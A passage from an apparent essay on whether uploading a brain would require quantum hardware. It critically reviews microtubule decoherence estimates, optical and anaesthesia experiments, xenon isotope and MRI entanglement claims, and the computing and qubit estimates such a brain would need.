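In the fluid inside a neuron, τ_c is about 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹³ seconds. For a superposition of firing and resting, the formula raises the estimated lifetime from 10⁻²⁰ seconds to about 10⁻¹⁷, still far too short to matter. Dewan thinks that memory near microtubules might last several powers of ten longer than in water. A memory of a nanosecond would raise a lifetime of 10⁻¹³ seconds to 10⁻¹¹. Raising it to a millisecond would require a memory of 10⁷ seconds, or almost four months.

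It is also unclear whether Dewan's correction applies to Tegmark's microtubule figure. Dewan says Tegmark assumed surroundings without memory. That is true of the collision estimates for neurons, but the microtubule formula treats the nearby ion as essentially stationary, which amounts to a very long memory and so already includes the slow start Dewan describes. Dewan states that the result doesn't establish functional quantum coherence in microtubules, only that Tegmark's argument can't exclude it.

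### Counting interactions instead of seconds

In a paper dated October 2026, Kopel argued that this debate should count how many times a qubit can interact with its surroundings before it can no longer stay entangled with anything else, rather than measure time in seconds. The estimates in seconds for microtubules, from Tegmark's to the longest from Hagan and colleagues, span twelve powers of ten.

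For a simple kind of collision, in which the qubit exchanges energy with its surroundings, a formula gives the answer as a whole number. The answer depends on how strong each collision is and whether the surroundings count as "hot". Nuclear spins at body temperature are as hot as possible in this sense, because they point up and down almost equally often. Some molecular vibrations are effectively frozen at the same temperature, because heat rarely has enough energy to excite them.

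| Damping per collision | Interactions survived, nuclear spins as surroundings | Interactions survived, a nearly frozen vibration as surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 76 |
| 1% | 176 | 792 |
| 0.1% | 1,762 | 7,955 |

Making each collision ten times weaker allows about ten times as many interactions, while switching from the hottest surroundings to nearly frozen ones allows only about 4.5 times as many. So the common objection that the brain is too warm for quantum computing is incomplete without an account of which parts of the surroundings the qubit interacts with, and how strongly.

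Kopel's measure is useful for judging a proposed quantum computer, because a computation also proceeds in steps. But a brain has to produce its results on time, so the count of interactions eventually has to be converted into seconds. At 1% damping and one collision every 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, for example, 176 interactions would take about 2 × 10⁻¹² seconds. The strength and rate of the collisions are the kind of microscopic detail that Tegmark and his critics dispute, and someone still has to measure them. Kopel doesn't claim that the brain contains qubits or that the model describes one.

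### What a long-lived state would leave unproved

A long decoherence time would not by itself show that the brain computes with quantum states. Magnetic resonance scanners detect hydrogen nuclei in the brain's water whose spins stay in step for roughly a tenth of a second, about as long as the most optimistic microtubule estimate, but researchers don't take this as evidence that the water computes. Fisher's phosphorus spins might stay in step for longer, but they too would need a way to process information.

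For the brain to run a quantum computation, signals from synapses would have to set the qubits' starting states, and the qubits would then have to change one another in a regular way. At the ten million switches a second that Hameroff proposed for tubulin, a superposition that lasted 10⁻⁴ seconds would allow about a thousand steps, while one that lasted 10⁻¹³ seconds would allow none. Mavromatos and colleagues suggest that the proteins linking microtubules could act as logic gates, but nobody has shown one operating on a quantum state. The experiments on energy transfer in microtubules, covered in the next section, don't show this either.

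A long computation also needs error correction, because small errors build up with each step. Hagan and colleagues suggest that the computation could run along a microtubule's columns while error correction follows spiral paths around the tube. The numbers of rows in the left-handed and right-handed spirals are consecutive Fibonacci numbers, which Penrose has suggested might be ideal for error correction. The proposed layout does not specify which molecules would detect an error without disturbing the stored information, or how they would repair it.

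Finally, the result has to affect when neurons fire. Tegmark argues that a quantum system loses its coherence as soon as it interacts with neurons, even if it was well isolated before. This is a serious problem for theories that require neurons and quantum states to interact continuously. It doesn't rule out a system whose quantum steps finish before its ordinary chemical products affect neurons, as probably happens in the bird compass.

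Hagan and colleagues propose a cycle of this kind, in which actin gel isolates the microtubules while they compute, then turns liquid so they can exchange signals with the rest of the cell. Experimenters have linked cycles of actin gelation to neurotransmitter release, but actin could influence release without any quantum computation. To show that the quantum state affects firing, an experiment would have to disrupt that state while leaving the cell's ordinary chemistry unchanged, and show that the neuron then fires at different times.

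## Experiments on microtubules, anaesthesia and the living brain

The experiments that supporters of quantum theories cite most often do not meet that standard. Some measure light or electrical signals in microtubules outside the body, some test whether microtubules or nuclear spins affect anaesthesia, and one looked for entanglement in people in a brain scanner.

### Energy transfer between tryptophans

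Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and emits some of it at a longer wavelength a few nanoseconds later. An excited tryptophan can also pass its energy to a neighbour. In *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (2023), Kalra, Benny and colleagues, including Hameroff and Penrose, measured how far this energy travels. They assembled microtubules from pig tubulin and attached a dye to some of the tubulin molecules. The dye takes energy from the tryptophans, which shortens their glow. If a small amount of dye shortens the glow a lot, the energy must be travelling some distance to reach it.

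The researchers ran each measurement three to five times. In microtubules, the energy spread over about 6.6 nanometres, slightly less than the width of one tubulin molecule. In free tubulin, it spread over 4 nanometres. Adding the anaesthetic etomidate to the microtubules reduced the distance to 5.6 nanometres, and isoflurane reduced it to 5.8.

When the team used the standard theory to simulate energy hopping from one molecule to the next, the energy travelled only about 1.5 nanometres. In their critical review *Quantum theories of consciousness*, Ma and Wang (2026) think a quantum wave spreading along the microtubule explains the difference more naturally. But Kalra and colleagues suggest simpler reasons. The standard theory treats each molecule's charges as if they sat at a single point, which is a poor approximation when two molecules almost touch, as some do in tubulin. Overlap between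 their electron clouds could also speed up the hopping without any long-lived superposition. Kalra and colleagues describe their distance as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The anaesthetics' effect on energy transfer can't by itself explain unconsciousness, because Kalra and colleagues found that picrotoxin, a drug that overexcites the brain and causes convulsions, also reduced the transfer of energy to the dye. In the team's simulations, both anaesthetics bound weakly at 16 places on tubulin, with no clear preference among them. The researchers attribute the reduced transfer to a change in how the protein weakens electric forces. They think living things are unlikely to use tubulin's ability to collect light.

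Ma and Wang cite a 2024 follow-up that found an excited state in microtubules lasting about 10⁻⁸ seconds. The follow-up extends the original work but is not an independent replication, because Kalra was on both teams.

### Collective emission of ultraviolet light

When several molecules share one excitation, the light waves they give off can add up, and the group then emits faster than a single molecule would. Physicists call this superradiance. Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues looked for superradiance in microtubules with a large calculation and a fairly simple measurement (*Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, 2024).

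The calculation used the known positions of tryptophans in single microtubules, in bundles like those in nerve fibres, and in centrioles, which are barrel-shaped structures made of 27 microtubules. The largest networks had more than 100,000 tryptophans. In the model, the brightest shared states emit their light within hundreds of femtoseconds and the darkest take tens of seconds, compared with 1.9 nanoseconds for a lone tryptophan.

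The researchers shone steady ultraviolet light on solutions of tryptophan, pig tubulin and pig microtubules, using five fresh solutions of each. They measured the quantum yield, which is the share of absorbed light that is re-emitted, but did not time the process. Counting only the light that tryptophan absorbed, the yield was 12.4% for tryptophan alone, 10.6% for tubulin and between 15.7% and 19.5% for microtubules. The range for microtubules is wide because they scatter light, and scattered light is hard to tell from absorbed light.

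The increase from tubulin to microtubules fits the prediction, but it has another possible explanation. If Γ is the rate at which a molecule loses its energy as light and Γₙ is the rate at which it loses energy in other ways, mostly as heat, then

quantum yield = Γ/(Γ + Γₙ)

A rise in yield from 10.6% to between 15.7% and 19.5% could mean that the tryptophans emit 1.6 to 2 times as fast, which would be superradiance, or that they lose 36% to 51% less energy in other ways, perhaps because water disturbs them less inside a microtubule. The model rules out the second explanation only by assuming that the other losses stay the same. Babcock and colleagues note that tryptophan's yield in different proteins ranges from about a tenth of its value in water to nearly three times that value, so a protein's structure can easily change it by this much. Measuring how long the glow lasts would help to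 decide between the explanations, because faster emission would shorten it and smaller losses would lengthen it.

Even if the effect is real, it would be fairly easy to simulate, because the model has only one excitation in the network at a time. Describing N molecules that share one excitation takes N numbers, not the 2ᴺ needed for N qubits in general. This is how the team could calculate the behaviour of a centriole with 112,320 tryptophans on a classical computer. Collective emission also occurs in classical systems, since a group of radio antennas driven in step loses its energy faster than one antenna.

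It is also unclear what would excite the tryptophans in a brain. Each photon of this ultraviolet light carries about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 14 times the energy a cell gets from splitting one GTP molecule. Living cells give off an extremely faint glow, some of it ultraviolet, when oxygen damages their molecules. Babcock and colleagues say the connection between this glow, the cell's metabolism and tryptophan networks is far from clear.

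### What disorder does to the network

The atoms in a real microtubule are always moving, so no two tryptophans have exactly the same surroundings. Babcock and colleagues included random differences in the tryptophans' energies, about as large as heat would cause, and still found a raised quantum yield. But quantum yield is a property of the whole network, and it can stay raised even if distant molecules no longer share a quantum state.

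In *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks*, a modelling study from February 2026, Gassab, Pusuluk and Craddock tracked how quantum states shared among tryptophans changed over time. They began with the eight tryptophans of a single tubulin molecule. Coherence between the tryptophans fell sharply within about a nanosecond and had nearly gone after five when the simulation started from the brightest state, but coherence and entanglement lasted throughout the 80 nanoseconds simulated when it started from the darkest. In larger networks, random differences in the tryptophans' energies and positions suppressed long-range transport.

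Even the short times are probably too long, because the equations for a single tubulin let an excitation leave the network only as light. By Babcock's figures, a tryptophan in water loses energy in other ways about seven times as fast as it emits light, and a state too dark to emit is not specially protected from those losses. The same applies to the dark states that last tens of seconds in Babcock's model.

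Broader work in quantum biology gives similar reasons for caution. *What is quantum biology?*, a 2026 overview, treats it as an open question whether useful quantum effects extend beyond a few nanometres in living things. It mentions some polymers in which an excitation spreads coherently over extraordinary distances, but only when the polymers are free of disorder.

### Electrical resonances

Since 2013 a group led by Anirban Bandyopadhyay has reported that microtubules respond strongly to electrical signals at particular frequencies, from thousands to trillions of cycles a second. The group first studied single microtubules taken from brains, then neurons grown in a dish. Hameroff and Penrose used these frequencies to support the faster version of their theory.

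Bandyopadhyay's group got its most interesting results from neurons. According to *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024), rapid oscillations in microtubules matched the firing of neurons better than the voltage across the cells' membranes did. When the group applied electromagnetic waves at the microtubules' resonant frequencies, the voltage difference between two neighbouring neurons changed.

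Resonance doesn't require quantum coherence. Guitar strings and radio tuning circuits resonate without it. At ten million cycles a second, the smallest unit of vibrational energy is about 650,000 times smaller than the typical energy of heat at body temperature. The two become equal only at about 6 trillion cycles a second. This is why engineers cool qubits that work at a few billion cycles a second to near absolute zero. Most of the reported resonances would therefore look classical unless something isolated them from heat.

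The neuron results could also have a more ordinary cause. Firing moves ions, which changes the electrical surroundings of the microtubules, so a correlation doesn't show which came first. Waves sent into the dish might also act directly on the cell membranes. Ma and Wang say that independent studies still need to establish whether the effects are stable and reproducible, and whether they meet the conditions Orch OR needs.

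If other laboratories confirmed that microtubule vibrations help to time a neuron's spikes, that would be evidence for claim 2, that microtubules process information classically. An emulation that modelled only spikes and synapses would then be missing something, even if no quantum physics were involved.

### Why these effects are not computation

When a tryptophan absorbs a photon, the energy passes among a few of its neighbours and then leaves as light or heat. For this to be a computation, the cell's inputs would have to set the excitation's starting state, and the cell would have to use the result. None of the optical experiments tested either condition.

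The times are also too short for the switching that Hameroff proposed. A tubulin would change state once every 100 nanoseconds, but Gassab and colleagues followed even their longest-lived state for only 80 nanoseconds. A neuron's spike lasts much longer, about a millisecond, or a million nanoseconds.

Supporters sometimes treat the lifetime of an excitation as if it were a decoherence time. Ma and Wang suggest 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ seconds as a reasonable range for coherence times in microtubules, partly because excited states have lasted that long. But a molecule can stay excited long after any superposition with its neighbours has gone, as happens in photosynthesis.

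A very brief event can have a lasting effect if it starts a chemical reaction, as in the bird compass. Babcock and colleagues cite experiments in which ultraviolet light made microtubules rearrange, so such an effect is plausible there too. But an emulation could represent such a reaction by its measured rate.

### The standard account of anaesthesia

Anaesthetics are useful for studying consciousness because they remove it temporarily. Orch OR implies that they do this by disturbing quantum states in microtubules. Most researchers instead think they act on proteins that control signals between neurons.

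The best-known target of the inhaled anaesthetic isoflurane is the GABA-A receptor, an ion channel that quiets neurons when it opens. *General anesthesia and depth of anesthesia (DoA) evaluation methods in laboratory animals* (2026) reviews evidence that isoflurane increases the current through these channels and prolongs the quieting signals. Some mutations in the receptor weaken the drug's effect. Isoflurane also reduces neurotransmitter release and activates neurons that promote sleep.

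Quintana, Morgan and colleagues (2012), in *Altered Anesthetic Sensitivity of Mice Lacking Ndufs4*, point out that experiments on whole animals do not support the receptor as the only target. They studied mice with a defect in their mitochondria because similar defects make worms and children unusually sensitive to inhaled anaesthetics. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (2026) describes a possible route, in which isoflurane interferes with mitochondria and reduces the supply of ATP at the nerve ending, so the cell has trouble recycling the packets that hold neurotransmitter. The review doesn't find one mitochondrial mechanism that all anaesthetics share.

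Researchers are still finding new targets of anaesthetics. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* (2025) identifies one, a channel that releases calcium inside cells. The researchers changed one amino acid in the mouse version so that isoflurane no longer activated it, and mice with the altered channel were more resistant to the drug. This kind of experiment provides strong evidence because it changes the suspected target and almost nothing else.

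Supporters of Orch OR think the lack of a single explanation for anaesthesia leaves room for theirs. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* cites the Meyer-Overton correlation, an old finding that anaesthetics are stronger the more easily they dissolve in oil. On the supporters' view, all anaesthetics act in oily pockets inside tubulin. Khan and colleagues add that a large body of work, ending with a 2008 paper by Eger and colleagues, ruled out the receptors and ion channels as a single common target but did not rule out microtubules.

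However, the 2008 paper was about how anaesthetics stop animals moving, which is not the same as making them unconscious. Many proteins have oily pockets, and anaesthetics may not share a common target, because drugs that disturb the brain in different ways could all cause unconsciousness.

### A microtubule drug and isoflurane in rats

Khan and colleagues, who work in Wiest's laboratory at Wellesley College, tested the microtubule explanation with epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules and reaches the brain. They put eight male rats in a chamber with 4% isoflurane and timed how long each took to lose its righting reflex. A rat had lost the reflex if it failed to turn over within 30 seconds of being placed on its back. Each rat had three to six sessions before its first dose of epothilone B and eight to eleven after. Those timing the rats didn't know which injections contained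 the drug.

After the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose the reflex, with a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 109 seconds. Seven of the eight took longer. Khan and colleagues conclude that isoflurane causes unconsciousness at least partly by binding to microtubules.

The experiment couldn't fully separate the drug's effect from the tolerance that rats can develop to isoflurane, because every session with the drug came after every session without it. No group received dummy injections on the same schedule. The researchers used pairs of sessions two days apart, before the drug, to estimate that tolerance might add about 40 seconds. They considered this an upper estimate because it didn't differ significantly from zero, and they thought it was too small to explain the whole 69 seconds.

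But other figures in the paper suggest that tolerance is a more serious problem. When the researchers left out eight outlying measurements, the confidence interval fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, which includes their 40-second estimate for tolerance. Four rats that never received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds over about 70 days. After a break of 41 days, their times rose by 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as in the drugged rats. At that rate, times would rise by 72 seconds over the 16 days that Khan and colleagues used in their calculation.

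The comparison is rough, because the undrugged rats were older and had breathed isoflurane many more times. Across pairs of sessions two days apart, these rats even seemed to be getting faster, though again not significantly. The drug may have had some effect, but the experiment can't show how much.

Even a clear effect wouldn't show how microtubules are involved. They carry supplies to synapses, so a drug that stiffens them could change how neurons signal. Khan and colleagues accept that their result may be consistent with classical theories, but argue that it favours quantum ones because only those predicted it. The point is fair but modest, because a classical theory that makes no predictions about microtubules isn't wrong if they turn out to matter.

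### The opposite result in mice

Li, You and colleagues (2025) reported a better-controlled experiment in *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*. They randomly divided male mice into groups of 11 or 12, gave each group a drug or salt water for two to five weeks, and then raised the isoflurane in small steps. The testers didn't know which treatment each mouse had received. The table shows the concentration at which half the mice lost the righting reflex.

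| Drug | Effect on microtubules | Isoflurane needed, with drug | Isoflurane needed, with salt water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | Stabilises | 0.75% | 0.97% |
| Paclitaxel | Stabilises | 1.05% | 0.98% |
| Vinblastine | Breaks down | 0.74% | 0.98% |
| Morphine | Indirect | 1.16% | 0.97% |

Epothilone D is closely related to the drug Khan and colleagues used, but it made the mice easier to anaesthetise, not harder. Vinblastine acts on microtubules in the opposite way, yet it had almost the same effect on the mice. Paclitaxel made them slightly harder to anaesthetise, though little of it reaches the brain.

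Wiest nevertheless writes, in *Conscious active inference II* (2025), that the mouse study "dramatically confirmed" an interaction between microtubule drugs and isoflurane. Ma and Wang say it broadly replicated the rat result. The mouse study did show that the drugs change sensitivity to isoflurane, but Khan predicted that stabilising microtubules would delay unconsciousness, and epothilone had the opposite effect in the mice. The animals, doses and tests all differed, so both results could be right. If they are, the effect of stabilising microtubules depends on details that Orch OR doesn't specify.

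The mouse results also have ordinary explanations. Epothilone D changed the acidity and carbon dioxide level of the animals' blood. The control mice received plain salt water without the solvents that some of the drugs needed, which Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

Other evidence is mixed. Women who had taken paclitaxel or similar drugs before breast cancer surgery needed more opioid painkiller and had a larger rise in blood pressure when surgeons made the first cut. But they didn't need more anaesthetic, and their heart rates were no different. In tadpoles, drugs that stabilise microtubules altered the effect of an experimental anaesthetic. Microtubules may well play some part in anaesthesia, but none of these results requires quantum effects to explain it.

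### Xenon isotopes

Xenon is a chemically inert gas and a good anaesthetic. Its isotopes have the same electrons and almost the same mass, but some have nuclear spin and others don't. In 2018 Na Li and colleagues gave each of four groups of mice a different isotope and estimated the concentration at which half of each group would lose the righting reflex. *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* (Smith, Zadeh Haghighi and colleagues, 2021) lists the results.

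| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Concentration needed |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 105% |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 99% |
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 70% |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 72% |

The xenon isotopes with spin were about 30% less potent. This is the most striking of the animal results because mass explains it poorly. Nearly all of the change in potency falls between xenon-131 and xenon-132, which differ in mass by less than 1%. Xenon-132 and xenon-134 differ by more but were almost equally potent.

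A mouse has to breathe oxygen, so it can't breathe 99% or 105% xenon at normal pressure. These two highest figures must depend on extrapolation or on raised pressure. Small differences in gas purity could also affect the results, since suppliers have to separate the isotopes.

The usual explanation for xenon's effect is that it blocks the NMDA receptor, a channel that excites neurons, by competing with a molecule the receptor needs to open. *Magnetic field effects in biology* (2022) presents both this explanation and the possibility that xenon takes part in an electron transfer. Smith and colleagues propose that the transfer creates a radical pair, as light does in the bird's eye. Xenon's nuclear spin would then alter how much of each chemical product forms.

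If that is right, it would be an important discovery of a real quantum effect in the brain. An emulation could still handle it with a table, as with the bird compass. Xenon isn't normally in the brain, so the finding would matter to an upload only if radical pairs also affect the brain without it.

Neven and colleagues, who want to build on the xenon result, described it in 2024 with the caveat "if confirmed". In April 2026 Ma and Wang still listed it among the findings that need verification. They also report a related experiment from 2020, in which Chen and colleagues deepened anaesthesia in mice by injecting their brains with a chemical that binds calcium, then reversed the effect by adding calcium back. Calcium-43, which has nuclear spin, worked no differently from calcium-40, which has none. That counts against a general role for nuclear spin in anaesthesia, and against Fisher's theory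 in particular, but xenon could still have a mechanism of its own.

Khan and colleagues also mention an experiment in which isoflurane and a similar anaesthetic interacted with entangled pairs of photons at the wavelength tested, but diethyl ether did not. Ether was one of the first surgical anaesthetics, so whatever the experiment detected isn't necessary for anaesthesia.

### Signals in the awake brain

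In *Cardiac-evoked long-range quantum entanglement in the conscious brain* (2018), Kerskens and López Pérez reported a possible sign of entanglement in living people. They published a revised version in 2022 as *Experimental indications of non-classical brain functions*.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses radio pulses to disturb the spins of hydrogen nuclei, most of them in water, and records the signal as they recover. The usual signal comes from spins that change direction one at a time. Kerskens and López Pérez looked for zero-quantum coherence, in which one spin flips up as another flips down. In ordinary liquids, its signal should be too weak to detect in fast scans. They adjusted a 3-tesla scanner to pick it up and studied 40 volunteers aged 18 to 46. A signal appeared with each heartbeat, but only when the volunteers were awake. It stopped as blood began to flow out through the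 large vein at the top of the head.

Kerskens and López Pérez borrow their argument for entanglement from proposed tests of quantum gravity. If an unknown system can entangle two systems that are known to be quantum, the unknown system must be quantum too. Here the known systems are the nuclear spins, and the unknown one is some brain process. They conclude that a process linked to consciousness probably entangled the spins.

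The argument works only if the signal comes from entanglement. At body temperature in a 3-tesla scanner, hydrogen spins are almost random, with only about ten more in every million pointing one way than the other. Physicists can detect coherence between pairs of these spins even when the spins aren't entangled.

Warren (2023), in *Comment on: ‘Experimental indications of non-classical brain function’*, challenged the interpretation. As Ma and Wang describe the criticism, brain pulsation and blood flow with each heartbeat could produce similar signals, and small changes to the scanner's settings can make them appear or vanish. Distant spins also influence one another through their ordinary magnetic fields, a well-known source of zero-quantum signals in liquids. In a published reply (2023), Kerskens and López Pérez said that such interactions had "certainly not" generated what they saw. Khan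 and colleagues side with them and note that Warren did not offer a classical account of the particular signal.

That is a gap in the criticism, but the burden of proof is on the people reporting entanglement. The link with being awake doesn't prove entanglement, because blood flow, breathing and heart rate all change during sleep. A later study by the same group linked the signal's complexity to age and short-term memory, but both are also related to the health of blood vessels.

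When Ma and Wang wrote their review in 2026, no independent group had published a peer-reviewed replication. This should be one of the easier disputes to resolve, because many hospitals have 3-tesla scanners and the settings are public. Ma and Wang recommend running the same scan on objects filled with liquid, on people under deep anaesthesia and at several centres, with the analysis fixed in advance. A pulsing liquid would be especially useful because it could show whether flow alone is enough to produce the signal. Confirming the signal would still not identify the brain process behind it, and nothing in the experiment suggests that microtubules are involved.

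### Tests against rival theories

Khan and colleagues say that Orch OR was the only theory in a research programme funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation to produce confirmatory evidence. They say the theory predicted that microtubules would show quantum effects at ordinary temperatures and that anaesthetics would inhibit those effects. The evidence is the energy-transfer experiment by Kalra and colleagues.

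That didn't test rival theories of consciousness against each other, because the others predict nothing about light in purified tubulin and so couldn't have failed. The first prediction was also fairly safe, because molecules in any material absorb and transfer light quantum mechanically. The second prediction came true, but picrotoxin had the same effect as the anaesthetics, so the result isn't specific to consciousness.

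A fairer test would measure something on which the theories disagree. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* (2026) proposes experiments whose results could at least count against the microtubule side. One would repeat Babcock's brightness measurements with isoflurane, propofol and xenon at the doses doctors use, and would also measure the timing of the glow. The proposal counts as refuted if neither the brightness nor the timing changes. Another would replace particular tryptophans in tubulin with other amino acids to see whether the extra brightness disappears.

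Both are worth doing, and the second could show fairly directly whether the tryptophan network is responsible for the brightness. But the drugs tested should include picrotoxin or another convulsant. Testing anaesthetics on cells or animals with the altered tubulin would be more informative still. If their microtubules kept their ordinary functions but lost the optical effect, and anaesthetics worked on them exactly as before, it would be hard to argue that the effect has anything to do with consciousness. Khan and colleagues suggest looking for changes in microtubule vibrations in living animals as they are anaesthetised, which would at least move the measurements into a brain. On its own, though, such a change could be a result of unconsciousness rather than its cause.

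### What each result supports

| Result | Do microtubules matter to brain function? | Do quantum effects occur? | Does quantum computation occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy transfer between tryptophans | Not tested | Yes, over a few nanometres | No evidence |
| Brighter ultraviolet emission from microtubules | Not tested | Plausible, but nobody timed the emission | No evidence |
| Electrical resonances | Possibly, if other laboratories confirm the neuron results | Not shown | No evidence |
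| Epothilone and isoflurane | Some support, but rats and mice disagree | Not tested | No evidence |
| Xenon isotopes | Not tested | Probably, if confirmed | No evidence |
| Heartbeat signals in MRI | Not tested | Disputed | No evidence |

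## What hardware and scanning a quantum brain would require

No experiment has shown that brains compute with quantum states. If they do, or if another claim about quantum brains is true, an upload could need anything from a large supercomputer to a device that uses undiscovered physics.

### An ordinary chemical brain

If claim 1 is right, and the brain is quantum only in the sense that all chemistry is, an emulation would run on a conventional supercomputer. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that running a human brain in real time would take 10¹⁸ operations a second at level 4 (spiking neurons), 10²² at level 5 (electrical compartments) and 10²⁵ at level 6 (metabolism). It would need 8,000 terabytes of memory at level 4 and a million terabytes at level 6. In November 2025 the fastest computer on the public Top500 list, El Capitan in California, ran at 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

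The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku gives a rough check on the level 5 figure. Fugaku is rated at about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and it took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity in ten million neurons. A human brain has 8,600 times as many neurons, so simulating one in real time would take about 275,000 Fugakus, or 10²³ operations a second, roughly ten times the roadmap's estimate.

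### Classical computing inside microtubules

Under Claim 2, every neuron contains an extra layer of classical computing. Tuszynski (2006) estimated its size. Each tubulin has two flexible tails that can stand up or lie flat, which gives four combinations. He allowed another four states for an electron inside the molecule and two for its energy supply, so a tubulin has 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 possible states. A medium-sized microtubule contains 16,250 tubulins. From this he estimated one gigabyte per neuron. With ten billion neurons and state changes about once a nanosecond, the brain would perform 10²⁸ operations a second.

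Tuszynski's estimate contains two errors that nearly cancel. Thirty-two states amount to five bits, so a microtubule of that size would store about 10 kilobytes, not the 100 he gives. He also assumes ten billion neurons, but the brain has 86 billion.

Hameroff has made several estimates, some of which appear in *A lifeboat for consciousness* (2009), a Lifeboat Foundation post in which he reprinted the last chapter of his 1987 book. The table scales his per-neuron figures to 86 billion neurons.

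| Estimate | Tubulins | Changes per second | Operations per second, whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hameroff, 1987 | 10¹⁵ in the brain | 10⁹ | 10²⁴ |
| Hameroff, 2009 | 10⁷ per neuron | 10⁷ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Hameroff and Penrose, 2014 | 10⁹ per neuron | 10⁷ | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| Tuszynski, 2006 | Not stated per neuron | About 10⁹ | 10²⁸ |

El Capitan would have to be more than 500,000 times faster to reach the lowest of these figures and about 5 billion times faster to reach the highest. Each figure is a number of molecules multiplied by a switching rate, and nobody has observed the molecules computing anything.

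The higher figures also conflict with the brain's energy supply. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each of Tuszynski's 10²⁸ operations a second erased a bit, the brain would need 30 megawatts. Microtubules could avoid this limit if their switching were reversible, or if most of it were thermal jostling. But an emulation could replace thermal jostling with random numbers instead of following it step by step.

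Sandberg and Bostrom object that if so much computing power fits inside each neuron, it is hard to see why animals evolved large brains, since neurons use a lot of energy.

Tubulins would also have to pass signals to one another. Georgiev and Glazebrook (2007) found that a disturbance in one tubulin's tail could not travel along the microtubule as a wave. Ions in the cell cancel electric fields within about 0.8 nanometres. The paper's results instead support a model in which the neuron's electrical activity acts directly on the tails and so affects how motor proteins move along the microtubule. An emulation could represent this effect with a few extra variables for each stretch of microtubule, which would take far less computing power than the table estimates.

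If individual tubulins do store information, a scan would have to read their states. The position of a tubulin's tail changes within nanoseconds and would not survive preservation, but a chemical mark might. Hameroff and Penrose propose that an enzyme called CaMKII, which becomes active when calcium enters a synapse, writes memories. Its six legs match the spacing of tubulins in the microtubule wall, so it could attach phosphate groups to them in a pattern. At one byte per tubulin and a billion tubulins per neuron, the scan would fill about 100 million terabytes. That matches the roadmap's storage estimate for level 8, which covers the states of protein complexes. No existing microscope can read such marks across a whole brain.

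### When a classical computer can simulate qubits

Claim 3, that the brain gains from real quantum computation, is the only one that might require a quantum computer. A full description of n entangled qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, so 50 qubits fill about 18 petabytes, and each additional qubit doubles the total. In November 2025 the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany announced a full simulation of 50 qubits, a record at the time, which used compression to fit the numbers into about 2 petabytes. With a thousand times as much memory, the same method would reach only 60 qubits. A program can save memory by adding up the contributions of every possible sequence of intermediate states, but then its running time grows exponentially.

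Many quantum systems are much easier to simulate than this. If the qubits are only weakly entangled, a program can store a small table of numbers for each qubit and link neighbouring tables. Suppose that wherever you cut a row of 1,000 qubits, you can write the row's state as a sum of at most 100 terms, each pairing a state of the left part with a state of the right part. Each table then needs at most 2 × 100 × 100 numbers, so the whole row needs at most 20 million, which would fit on a phone. Without the limit on entanglement, the row would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers.

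Strong entanglement can also be easy to simulate if it has a simple structure. The Gottesman-Knill theorem covers a family of quantum operations that can entangle any number of qubits but that a classical computer can still simulate. Simulating n qubits this way takes about 4n² bits of memory, or about 8 gigabytes for 130,000 qubits. A quantum computer has an advantage only when it also uses operations outside this family.

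Noise usually makes simulation easier too. The final result of a quantum computation is a sum of many contributions, and the ones that involve the most qubits over the most steps are both the hardest to calculate and the most exposed to noise. If each exposure weakens a contribution by 1%, 1,000 exposures leave 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004% of it. A program can often ignore contributions that small. In 2022 Dorit Aharonov and colleagues proved that, in principle, a classical computer can use this method to efficiently simulate typical random circuits with a constant level of noise.

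A noisy quantum system can still be hard to simulate classically, because a quantum computer can correct its errors if they are rare enough and it has a supply of fresh qubits. But noise narrows claim 3 considerably. To be beyond classical simulation, the brain's qubits would need large entangled groups, the right kind of operations, and either extremely low error rates or some form of error correction. In a forum thread started by lukeprog (2011), *Might whole brain emulation require quantum-level emulation?*, one commenter wrote that he had never seen a coherent description of a brain whose quantum parts couldn't be modelled separately. Another pointed out that a quantum computer would matter only if the brain used algorithms with a fundamental advantage over classical ones, and thought this unlikely.

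Estimates of what classical computers can't do have also been wrong before. In 2019 Google reported that its 53-qubit processor had finished in 200 seconds a task that would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. By 2022 a group in China had done an equivalent task in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors.

### The roadmap's count of qubits

Sandberg and Bostrom made two estimates of the quantum hardware a brain might need, both assuming that each microtubule stores one qubit. If all the microtubules in the brain form one entangled system, that system has 10¹⁶ qubits. If entanglement stays inside each cell, the emulation needs 10¹¹ linked quantum computers with 130,000 qubits each.

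The first number doesn't follow from the inputs they give, which are 7.1 microtubules per square micrometre of cross-section, a mean length of 768.9 micrometres, and neurons filling one thirtieth of the brain. If 7.1 microtubules cross each square micrometre, then each cubic micrometre contains 7.1 micrometres of microtubule. Dividing by the mean length gives the number of microtubules per cubic micrometre. For a brain of 1.4 × 10¹⁵ cubic micrometres,

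(7.1/768.9) × (1.4 × 10¹⁵/30) ≈ 4 × 10¹¹

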